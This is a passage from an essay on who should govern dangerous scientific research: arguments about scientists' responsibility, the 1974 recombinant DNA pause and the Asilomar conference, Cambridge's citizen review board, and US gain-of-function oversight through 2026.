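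Uncertainty is also a matter of degree. Thomas Douglas compares ordinary findings with one that has a known route to a weapon and known groups who want such a weapon. The second is more likely to cause harm, even if nobody can say how likely. A government considering selling arms to rebels in a civil war cannot predict what they will do with the guns either, but few people would say it may therefore ignore how they might use them. Wolpert's own position requires some foresight, because scientists who cannot predict any applications cannot put them in the public domain.

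In some experiments, the finding is itself the dangerous product. *On Genies and Bottles* (Koepsell, 2009) describes Australian researchers who inserted a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and produced a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Readers could in effect learn from their paper what to try with smallpox. No engineer had to turn the discovery into a technology, so there was no later stage at which to consider the ethics.

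Even where society can decide after the research is done how to use it, it may have little time to do so. Bridgman, in *Some of the broader implications of science*, held that it is up to us whether we use technology for good or ill, but he also observed that the gap between discovery and application was shrinking. Monbiot (1997), in *Science with Scruples*, doubts that the public decides freely even when it has the chance. He argues that there will be demand for any useful technology, and that society's ethics will change to accommodate that demand. His example, the contraceptive pill, is questionable, since many people would say that the public considered the pill and rightly changed its mind.

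### The cost of making scientists responsible

Percy Bridgman said that science could allow no handicaps, by which he meant social duties. When asked about physicists' guilt over the bomb, he said, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

The remark makes Bridgman sound more careless than he was. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) shows that he measured the behaviour of uranium and plutonium under high pressure for the Manhattan Project, and later signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged peace in response to the hydrogen bomb. On Jalloh's reading, he objected to others imposing duties on scientists, but not to scientists taking them on voluntarily.

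In March 1946, before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, Bridgman wrote to Hans Bethe about the possibility that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He was less worried about the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men", than about what might happen if the ocean did not explode and the public later learned how weak the safety argument had been. People might then suppress scientific freedom altogether. This gives even someone who cares only about science a reason to check carefully for disasters, since a field that is careless with other people's lives will probably not keep its freedom for long.

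Polanyi applies the argument to whole fields. He compares science to a huge jigsaw puzzle. Hardly any pieces will fit together if each helper gets a separate pile, but if everyone works on one puzzle in sight of the others, each helper can see from the latest piece what to try next. A director who told them where to put each piece would slow the whole team to the speed of one mind. Scientists coordinate the way the helpers do, by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Polanyi therefore thought that guiding science towards socially useful ends was "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

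This is a good argument against planning discoveries from a central office. It is much weaker against a rule that puts a few pieces out of bounds, because the helpers can carry on with the rest. They may work more slowly near the gap, which could be serious if the missing piece belongs to a vaccine, but they would not come to the standstill that Polanyi predicted under central direction.

Two points in Polanyi's account also count against leaving scientists alone. First, he says that none of the people who bring about the joint result intended it in advance. This makes research efficient, but it is also how mirror bacteria could come about. Second, his scientists are far from free of control. Referees reject papers, universities refuse posts and funders withhold grants, all according to shared standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality. A community that can enforce those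 standards without a central planner could presumably add one about danger, though it might apply it less well. Polanyi's system works because scientists can judge the fields next to their own, but the harm from a chemist's work may fall in immunology or ecology, several fields away.

Some researchers have a narrower, practical objection. One academic interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* said that a colleague screening molecules for drugs should not have to worry about "potential safety issues way down the line". That seems sensible for most chemistry, since early worries might lead her to discard something useful, but it would be a poor policy where the first successful experiment could itself start an epidemic. Thomas Douglas proposes that scientists make at least a rough check of likely uses, but only where there is a clear and severe risk, so most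 would have no extra work.

### Whether restraint is futile

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and later joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology* (1955), he argued that the world was in crisis because technology now had effects on the scale of the whole Earth. He thought banning one obnoxious technology would not help, because technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would be enough. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. People could only make a sequence of "small, correct decisions", and the qualities they needed were "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Dario Amodei reaches a similar conclusion, that stopping AI is untenable, but bases this more on rivalry between companies and states.

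Von Neumann may well be right about the long run. In the shorter run people can sometimes separate the dangerous product from the useful science around it. The biologists who called for a halt to mirror bacteria did not ask chemists to give up mirror proteins. The separation may not last, because each advance in the permitted work makes the forbidden step easier, but it could last long enough for someone to prepare a defence. Thomas Douglas adds that a small delay may grow, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. (By the same reasoning, it would also delay more of the protective research.)

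Thomas Douglas thinks a scientist might have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if her restraint changed nothing, much as someone might cut their own carbon emissions. Her restraint would keep her from taking part in the wrong, but it would do little for the people at risk. In Physics Today's *Martin Rees encouraging scientific responsibility*, the astronomer Rees says that if one country alone imposed regulations, its most dynamic researchers and companies would leave for a more permissive one. He still thinks scientists should forgo risky or unethical experiments.

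Koepsell argues against the common claim that someone will eventually make something dangerous, so well-meaning people should make it first. He calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because it would justify any research. It also assumes that the first group has good intentions, will keep them, and can contain what it makes.

Koepsell's main case is smallpox. By 1977 vaccination had eliminated the disease in nature, leaving official stocks of the virus in the United States and the Soviet Union. Some scientists argued for keeping the stocks for research, and the Soviet Union turned the virus into a weapon. In 1999 the United States again decided not to destroy its stock. Researchers then gave monkeys massive doses of the virus to try to develop an animal model of the disease, and their partial success became a further reason to keep it. Koepsell says that scientists were defending research against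 a threat that existed only because people had preserved the virus. That was a fair criticism of the early decisions, but it is weaker now that laboratories might recreate the virus from its genetic sequence, because destroying every known sample would no longer make smallpox extinct.

Koepsell proposes a test for when the argument from inevitability holds. He scores the risk of the research (*R*), the likelihood that others will independently make and use the thing (*L*), and the benefit of investigating now (*P*), and allows the research if *L* + *P* is greater than *R*. He gives smallpox research 90 for risk, 70 for likelihood and 10 for benefit, so it fails, because the total of 80 falls short of 90. The numbers are only illustrative, but adding likelihood to benefit is a mistake. If the likelihood rose to 95, the research would pass even if its benefit were zero and it protected nobody.

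Multiplying works better. Let *L* be the probability that others will cause the catastrophe anyway, *p* the share of that harm the research would prevent, and *r* the probability that the research itself adds an equally bad catastrophe. The research reduces the expected harm only if *L* × *p* is greater than *r*. If *L* is 70 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent, the research must add less than 7 percentage points of risk. If no defence is possible, *p* is zero, and the fact that others will cause the catastrophe anyway does not justify the research. Koepsell reaches the same conclusion about ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches.

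### What the public may decide

Wolpert's point that experts have no mandate holds up against these replies better than the rest of the case, but it also applies to some of the research he wanted to protect. He thought the public should control how people use knowledge, yet he also called it unacceptable to censor any attempt to understand nature. These positions conflict when the experiment itself is dangerous. A laboratory that makes a vaccine-resistant virus exposes its neighbours to a possible escape whether or not anyone uses the results, and it has decided for them that the knowledge is worth the risk.

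The point also applies to scientists who hold back. Koepsell wants individual researchers to do the calculation before they spread their ideas. But a researcher who drops a project may deprive other people of a treatment, and they have no more say in that than in the risk. A committee of biologists writing rules for biology would know more than any one of them, and would probably be less erratic, but it would have no more right to choose which dangers everyone else must live with. Supporters of self-governance therefore need another justification. They could argue that scientists act faster than legislatures, or that the public has knowingly delegated the job to them and can take it back.

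Even if the public has a good claim to decide, it cannot do so about a danger it has not heard of, so scientists will often have to act first. Wolpert would have them publish. That works well for research such as frog cloning, but publishing the mousepox result both warned of a danger and showed how to create it. The Australian team presented the result at a conference and in a journal, where anyone planning a weapon could learn of it as easily as the officials who needed to know.

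## The case for scientists governing themselves

Supporters of self-governance want scientists to make the rules for dangerous research and mostly enforce them. They argue that the people who do the experiments are the first to see what could go wrong and know the work well enough to write rules a laboratory can follow. Scientists can also revise the rules as soon as the evidence changes, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and more years to amend it.

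The obvious objection to self-governance is that scientists want to do the experiments and their careers depend on them, so they would not be impartial judges. Both sides usually cite the same example. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on rules for resuming the experiments.

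### How biologists noticed the danger

The worry began in 1971, two years before it reached most of the field. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the hybrids into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people.

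*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger in his planned experiment. He asked other scientists what they thought. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes him discussing the hazards with about 80 people in Sicily that summer, over beer until midnight. By the end of the year he had postponed the experiment. Mertz made hybrid molecules in 1972 but destroyed them without putting them into bacteria.

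A colleague from another laboratory saw the danger before the people planning the experiment did. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* suggests this was because the researchers working with viruses were increasingly biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to a microbiologist's precautions. When Berg had his staff tested in 1973, every one of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had all been exposed to the virus, although nobody reported falling ill.

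In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made the technique much easier. They joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid had a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and the hybrid multiplied in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at a Gordon Conference, an informal meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. That afternoon two researchers asked the meeting's chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee and agreed to publish the request.

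Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that other scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials to carry out what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and that when he asked whether they had considered the risks, he found they had not. The first claim for self-governance therefore holds only for some insiders, who saw the danger before any outsider could have but still had to persuade their colleagues.

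### The letter and the pause

The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, and he brought six other scientists together at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter appeared that July with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

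- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins, where the bacteria did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories also urged caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked NIH to write guidelines, and called an international meeting for early 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

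The scientists did some bargaining over whose work would stop. Fredrickson repeats an account by the journalist John Lear, in which Cohen learned that nobody at the MIT meeting was an expert on plasmids, worried that the committee would single out his field, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign. The wording also caused trouble, because *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read the result as a ban on research he had done for years.

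Even so, every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine, which calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science. The conditions were favourable, since only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, the pause covered only two types of work, and everyone knew a meeting would take place within months. Berg had lost more from his own earlier restraint. Yi argues that when Berg's laboratory stopped putting tumour virus genes into bacteria, it gave Cohen and Boyer the chance to clone genes with less alarming materials and become the legal inventors of the technique. When everyone joins a pause, cautious scientists don't lose out to others in this way, which is a good reason for a community to act together rather than leave restraint to individual conscience.

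### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the final list of participants for the February 1975 meeting. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers came to speak. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

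They had trouble agreeing. The working group on animal viruses had not realised its report was due and wrote it the evening before the conference opened. Six of its seven members thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses. The seventh, NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report opposing any experiments with animal virus DNA until somebody had developed safer carriers for it. The group working on plasmids proposed a detailed classification, and Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions.

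Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made agreement easier by promoting what he called biological containment. Scientists could use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, in addition to keeping organisms in with air locks and filters. This offered a way to do experiments that had looked too risky, and some participants stayed up that night to design a safer virus.

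On the third evening lawyers explained who might have to pay if someone fell ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote through the night and presented a statement in the morning. Shortly before lunch Berg called for a show of hands, and only four or five people voted against it. They included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law; Cohen, who protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording; and Watson. Anderson voted in favour, but later explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

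The final rules were more careful than the vote. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each matched to an experiment's estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
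| Low | No pipetting by mouth; only laboratory staff admitted; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting frog DNA into the safest bacteria available |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; bacteria proven unable to spread | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic |

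The rules ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The rules on animal viruses came close to what Lewis had wanted. Researchers were not yet to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues called all the rankings provisional, to be raised or lowered with experience.

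This supports the second claim for self-governance fairly well. A parliamentary committee probably would not have produced that table in four days, or thought of weakened bacteria at all. But Anderson was right that most participants knew more about DNA than about disease. The organisers themselves wrote that molecular biologists generally did not study how bacteria survive in the outside world and would need help from people who did.

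### From agreement to enforceable rules

A new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson, by then NIH director, released full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines kept four levels of physical containment and added three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

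The scientists had written most of the rules but had little power to enforce them. NIH had that power because it paid for most of the research. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, explains in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers knew they could lose their funding if they broke the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. Fredrickson imposed penalties affecting Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. NIH could not use its funding to enforce the rules on companies that took no federal money.

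Revision, the third supposed advantage, went less well. Scientists had made their rules in a few days, but changing them took years once a public agency had adopted them and the public was watching. By 1977 specialists had largely dismissed the fear that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous pathogen, yet NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Walters blames the 1976 guidelines for lacking a clear process for timely revision, so that proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. He also thinks that pressure from Congress and the health secretary may have slowed revision. Restrictions then fell away quickly, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of what remained. Some of the organisers of Asilomar had by then proposed abolishing the committee they had asked for.

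### The breach at San Francisco

The guidelines were half a year old when researchers at UCSF broke them. Several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which promised both scientific credit and a valuable drug. In January 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF began putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria with a new plasmid. He believed that NIH had approved the plasmid, but NIH also had to certify it for use and had not yet done so. Even though experts had written the rules for other experts, a busy researcher could miss the difference between approval and certification.

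The mistake was minor, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard. The researchers' conduct afterwards is more damaging to the case for self-governance. The newspaper also reported their claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but in Yi's account they discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria until 3 March, long enough to show that one batch contained the insulin gene. They later destroyed the bacteria and published a version of the experiment done with a certified plasmid. Some people doubted that they had done it as described, because they had finished only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid, and a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar work.

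The breach became public through rumours of a violation somewhere in California. A reporter telephoned Boyer to ask about them, and the university investigated. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among the young scientists racing for the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Colleagues evidently knew enough to talk, but it was nobody's job to listen to them. Self-governance relies heavily on peers noticing what officials would miss, and that is of little use if the only way to report a colleague is through a leak to the press.

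The guidelines still influenced the race. Boyer, who had founded Genentech with an investor in 1976, did not want to work in the high-containment laboratory that cloning the human insulin gene would require, so Genentech commissioned chemists to build an artificial gene. The rules were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA. An artificial gene contained none, so the company avoided both the danger the rules addressed and the delay they would have caused.

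### What the meeting left out

At the opening session Baltimore set aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons, because he thought the values and politics involved would obscure the technical discussion of safety. Benjamin Hurlbut and other scholars have since criticised this narrowing, and people objected to it at the time. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but when one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. They did not invite him. Biologists from the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public could take part, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

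Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Weapons had seemed a settled matter since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Discussing them would probably not have exposed those delegates, but it might have made the other participants less confident that containment was the whole problem, since air locks don't protect against a government that wants to release a pathogen.

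The patent is harder to excuse. Stanford applied for one on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter calling for a pause. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to discover this a few weeks before the conference. Berg had already told Stanford's licensing manager about his reservations about patenting academic work, and according to Yi, he now feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants did not know about the application, and when one of Boyer's co-authors asked Cohen about it during the meeting, Cohen would not discuss it. Stanford maintained that neither inventor would profit personally, and later argued that the patent could help safety because companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence.

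Berg's fear was reasonable, and the rules might have been the same if everyone had known about the patent. But while leaving out eugenics only limited the agenda, keeping quiet about the patent withheld information that participants and journalists needed to judge the advice they were hearing. People who govern themselves have no outsider checking them, so they have a stronger duty than most to declare their interests.

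### Responsibility, disruption or self-protection

Luis Campos, a historian who has studied the conference closely, says that people remember it as a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility, as a needless disruption that harmed science, or as an elitist, self-serving attempt to escape regulation (reported in Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

Watson came to hold the second view and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". None of the feared hazards has appeared, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and Fredrickson rightly insists that the later safety record should not count in judging the decision. Walters estimates that the pause and the guidelines together set the research back by two or three years at most, which seems a modest delay given what people knew. Anderson makes a better complaint, that more specialists in infectious disease would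 have reached a sounder estimate of the hazards sooner. He and a colleague presented evidence at the conference that the standard *E. coli* strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to avert government regulation. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, quotes Berg as warning that if the recommendations looked self-serving, "we will run the risk of having standards imposed". He went on, "We must start high and work down." This suggests that the threat of a law made the scientists' own rules stricter, though it does not show that the rules were a sham. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon passed its own rules, and members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, none of which became law. It is hard to say how strict the scientists would have been if nobody had been able to overrule them.

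The first and third readings are compatible, since people often behave well partly to keep their freedom. Asilomar is a better model for noticing a danger and agreeing on restraint than for maintaining restraint under pressure, because the pause was short and required little sacrifice, and the first race for a valuable product led to a breach. Scientists answered to one another and to their funder, and hardly at all to the public whose safety they were discussing.

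Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, argues in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* that the scientists performed responsibility in public by announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it. Philosophers of language call a promise a speech act because saying it changes what the speaker is obliged to do, and a public promise is harder to break. On Nerlich's account, the 1975 statement was such a promise, and NIH could turn it into a binding rule because it contained a definite commitment. The public was the audience for this promise but had no part in writing it.

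The description fits the 1975 statement less well than the 1974 letter. The letter's signatories bound themselves and invited others to join them. In the statement, the organisers mostly urged scientists to "use the proposals in this document as a guide" until national authorities produced their own codes. Still, the proposals were specific enough for NIH to adopt overnight, which probably mattered more than whether they were strictly promises.

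### The meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Cobb, who attended, writes that they came from six continents and included scientists, activists, artists, policymakers and members of Indigenous groups, and that a fifth were young researchers. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells (including mirror life), the release of engineered organisms and the public's role in all of these. They soon found that they could not agree on a position even within each theme. Instead, participants drafted short documents called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of those attending endorsed. The two on conservation issues, such as reviving extinct animals, set out the arguments on either side and expressed the hope that people could overcome their differences.

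The organisers had invited many of the kinds of people missing in 1975, but the agenda was still incomplete. Cobb notes that nobody debated human genetic engineering or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Participants also hardly discussed gain-of-function research, probably the most bitterly disputed work in biology, although the organisers had specifically raised it.

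Nerlich finds the many voices more honest than a forced consensus, but she objects that an entreaty calls on other people to act and commits its signatories to nothing. Cobb defends the entreaties as beginnings and points out that the 1975 Asilomar meeting had one limited aim, which participants could settle by a vote. Some of what made Asilomar undemocratic also made it productive. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky criticised its narrow guest list but admitted, as Fredrickson notes, that a wider one would have risked losing control of the issues.

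Factors other than size also help explain the difference. In 1975 participants had stopped work and wanted to start again, so failing to agree would have kept many of them from their next experiments. They also shared a technique, and many shared a funder. At the 2025 anniversary meeting, nobody's research depended on the outcome, and participants disagreed about the purpose of biotechnology as well as its safety. A large field might still agree on a narrow question if its members had something to lose by not agreeing.

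More people can undo somebody else's precaution now than in 1974, when Berg could have telephoned most of the people able to do the experiments he was worried about. Participants discussed the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that within a month of publication a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online.

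## The case for public authority over dangerous research

Someone can believe that scientists notice dangers first and write sensible rules, and still think that governments should have the last word. The people a laboratory accident would kill never agreed to the risk, and the scientists who judge whether that risk is acceptable want to do the research.

### Consent and self-interest

Medical researchers must obtain the consent of every volunteer in a trial. A laboratory working on a virus that could cause a pandemic cannot do the same, because the risk falls on everyone, and no research could happen if each person had a veto. A collective decision has to replace individual consent. An elected government is the obvious candidate to make it, because many of the people at risk can question the government and vote it out.

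Public authority over dangerous research would not unfairly single out biologists. Drivers and builders also endanger strangers without asking them, and the public sets speed limits and building codes through its representatives rather than leaving them to drivers and builders. A stronger objection is that an outbreak that began in an American laboratory would kill people in other countries, who have no vote in American elections. Those people have a good claim to an international agreement, but letting scientists govern themselves would not help them, since they do not elect the scientists either.

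Self-interest can also distort the judgement of honest people. In *Spineless. Again*, the virologist Wain-Hobson argues that a few of his colleagues benefit professionally from making viruses more dangerous while some 8 billion people bear the risk. If a hypothetical experiment had a one-in-100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that killed 10 million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives, but the average person's chance of dying would be only one in 80 million. Laboratory staff would be more exposed than most people, but the fear for one's own life that keeps pilots careful would still do little to restrain them.

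Officials have interests too. A regulator will be blamed for permitting an experiment that starts an outbreak, but will probably never learn that an experiment they forbade would have led to a vaccine. Public authority can therefore replace a bias towards going ahead with a bias towards stopping. An agency that funds the research and also reviews it may have both biases.

### Acceptance now, distrust later

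Benjamin Hurlbut, who also criticizes Asilomar's narrow agenda, argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the meeting's real legacy is a model in which scientists regulate themselves and expect public trust in return. The model may win acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but he says it has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust" instead. This is plausible, because people who had no part in a decision have little reason to defend it when something goes wrong.

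Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy, argues in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that formal risk assessment gives precise answers to questions that specialists have already chosen. She wants decision-makers also to ask questions that experts tend to leave out: how the problem was framed, who is most vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and what people have learned from earlier failures. Biologists have no special expertise in most of these questions. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha applied this argument to gene editing. They objected to treating Asilomar as a model because it let scientists define what the public should worry about.

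The years after Asilomar fit both Hurlbut's thesis and a rival one. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations in town meetings, legislatures and courts. He thinks scientists put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves voluntarily. On that view, the public became afraid because scientists had announced a danger, and a more open meeting would not have prevented this. Britain offers a rough comparison. From 1976 its advisory group on genetic manipulation included trade unionists and public-interest representatives, and the early dispute there was calmer than the American one. Yet Britain later had one of the fiercest revolts against genetically modified food, so giving lay people a few seats on a committee does not secure lasting trust.

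Some scientists have moved towards Hurlbut's conclusion for practical reasons. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thinks it was right to bring the experts together in 1975, because so few people did the work. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that he now thinks researchers should not be the only ones with a say, because the tools are cheap and widespread and the stakes are higher.

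### The citizens of Cambridge

The best-known test of lay judgement began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk recombinant DNA work. Some of Harvard's own biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, publicly opposed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci backed them. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* reports that on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council debated a total ban at both Harvard and MIT in a heated, televised meeting. At a second, calmer meeting in July, the council set up a study commission and asked the universities to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the halt.

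The commission, called the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, had eight citizen members, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. A heating-oil businessman chaired it. The others included a nun, a physician, a structural engineer, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. The members spent months questioning scientists on both sides and held a trial-style debate in which opponents and supporters challenged one another's evidence.

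In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines. It also called for training for laboratory staff, checks on whether the bacteria were surviving in the people who worked with them, and a city committee to oversee compliance. The council made the rules law the next month.

The city's decision counts against the fear that ordinary people will simply ban what they do not understand. A sceptic could say that the city spent half a year reaching roughly the answer the scientists had given it, but the delay also allowed representatives of the people living next to the laboratories to make the decision, which Asilomar could not do. Because the rules were now law, they applied to companies as well as to universities with federal grants.

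The board had advantages that public bodies often lack. It had one question to answer, months to study it, and experts who disagreed openly, so its members could weigh opposing arguments. Legislatures elsewhere did less well. According to Xconomy, New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it after furious lobbying by biologists, including Norton Zinder, who had helped start the 1974 pause. A federal bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other.

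Cambridge also lost research for a time. Thomas Maniatis left his Harvard laboratory to do his experiments under tighter security at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, and the new company Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva. But Biogen came to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology under its own ordinance.

### The rules on gain-of-function research

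The federal government has had a much harder time with gain-of-function research. In late 2011, after the Fouchier and Kawaoka groups had made bird flu spread between ferrets, a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of the two papers. The researchers announced their voluntary pause in January 2012. The board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full.

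When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said that laboratories in countries still working on their rules, including the United States, should wait. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published two documents on oversight a month later. The pause had given officials time to act, but it began only after the experiments were finished.

Accidents in federal laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, led the government to impose its own pause. That October it stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced it with a review system. Agencies such as NIH were to identify proposals likely to involve enhanced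 pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and a departmental panel would weigh the risks and benefits before the agencies funded the work.

The panel reviewed only three proposals in its first five years, by the usual count. In 2019 a journalist, rather than HHS, told the public that the department had approved two bird flu projects. Reason (2025) reports a long-standing complaint that neither the pause nor the framework restrained the most dangerous experiments. The low count might mean that few projects met the definition, or that NIH staff referred too few of those that did. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS published neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning.

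In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised HHS to standardise its terms so that reviewers would pick out proposals consistently, and to tell the public who reviewed them and how they applied the criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) records that HHS had done neither by December 2025. Federal departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade.

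A wider policy followed in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy sent more studies to special review, though fewer than officials first proposed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. But he regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky work, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times.

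NIH had told researchers to submit the documents required by the new policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. In June NIH (2025) announced that it would immediately terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function projects, and it suspended others that might qualify. The replacement, the July 2026 policy, took more than 14 months and for the first time bans federal funding outright for the most dangerous category of research.

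By the second half of November 2026, the ban existed but the process for deciding borderline cases was unfinished. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said in July that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency issued its own rules and an outside review body existed. One passage of the policy allowed 120 days for the rules, and another allowed 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the NIH rules as pending.

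### Where the oversight broke down

Officials have never settled on what to oversee. The 2014 pause clearly named three kinds of virus but covered nothing else. The 2017 system concentrated on pathogens that were both highly contagious and highly lethal. Covid made that definition look too narrow. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained, Covid kills a small share of those it infects but is so contagious that it still devastated the world, and the government's advisers proposed widening the definition to cover such pathogens.

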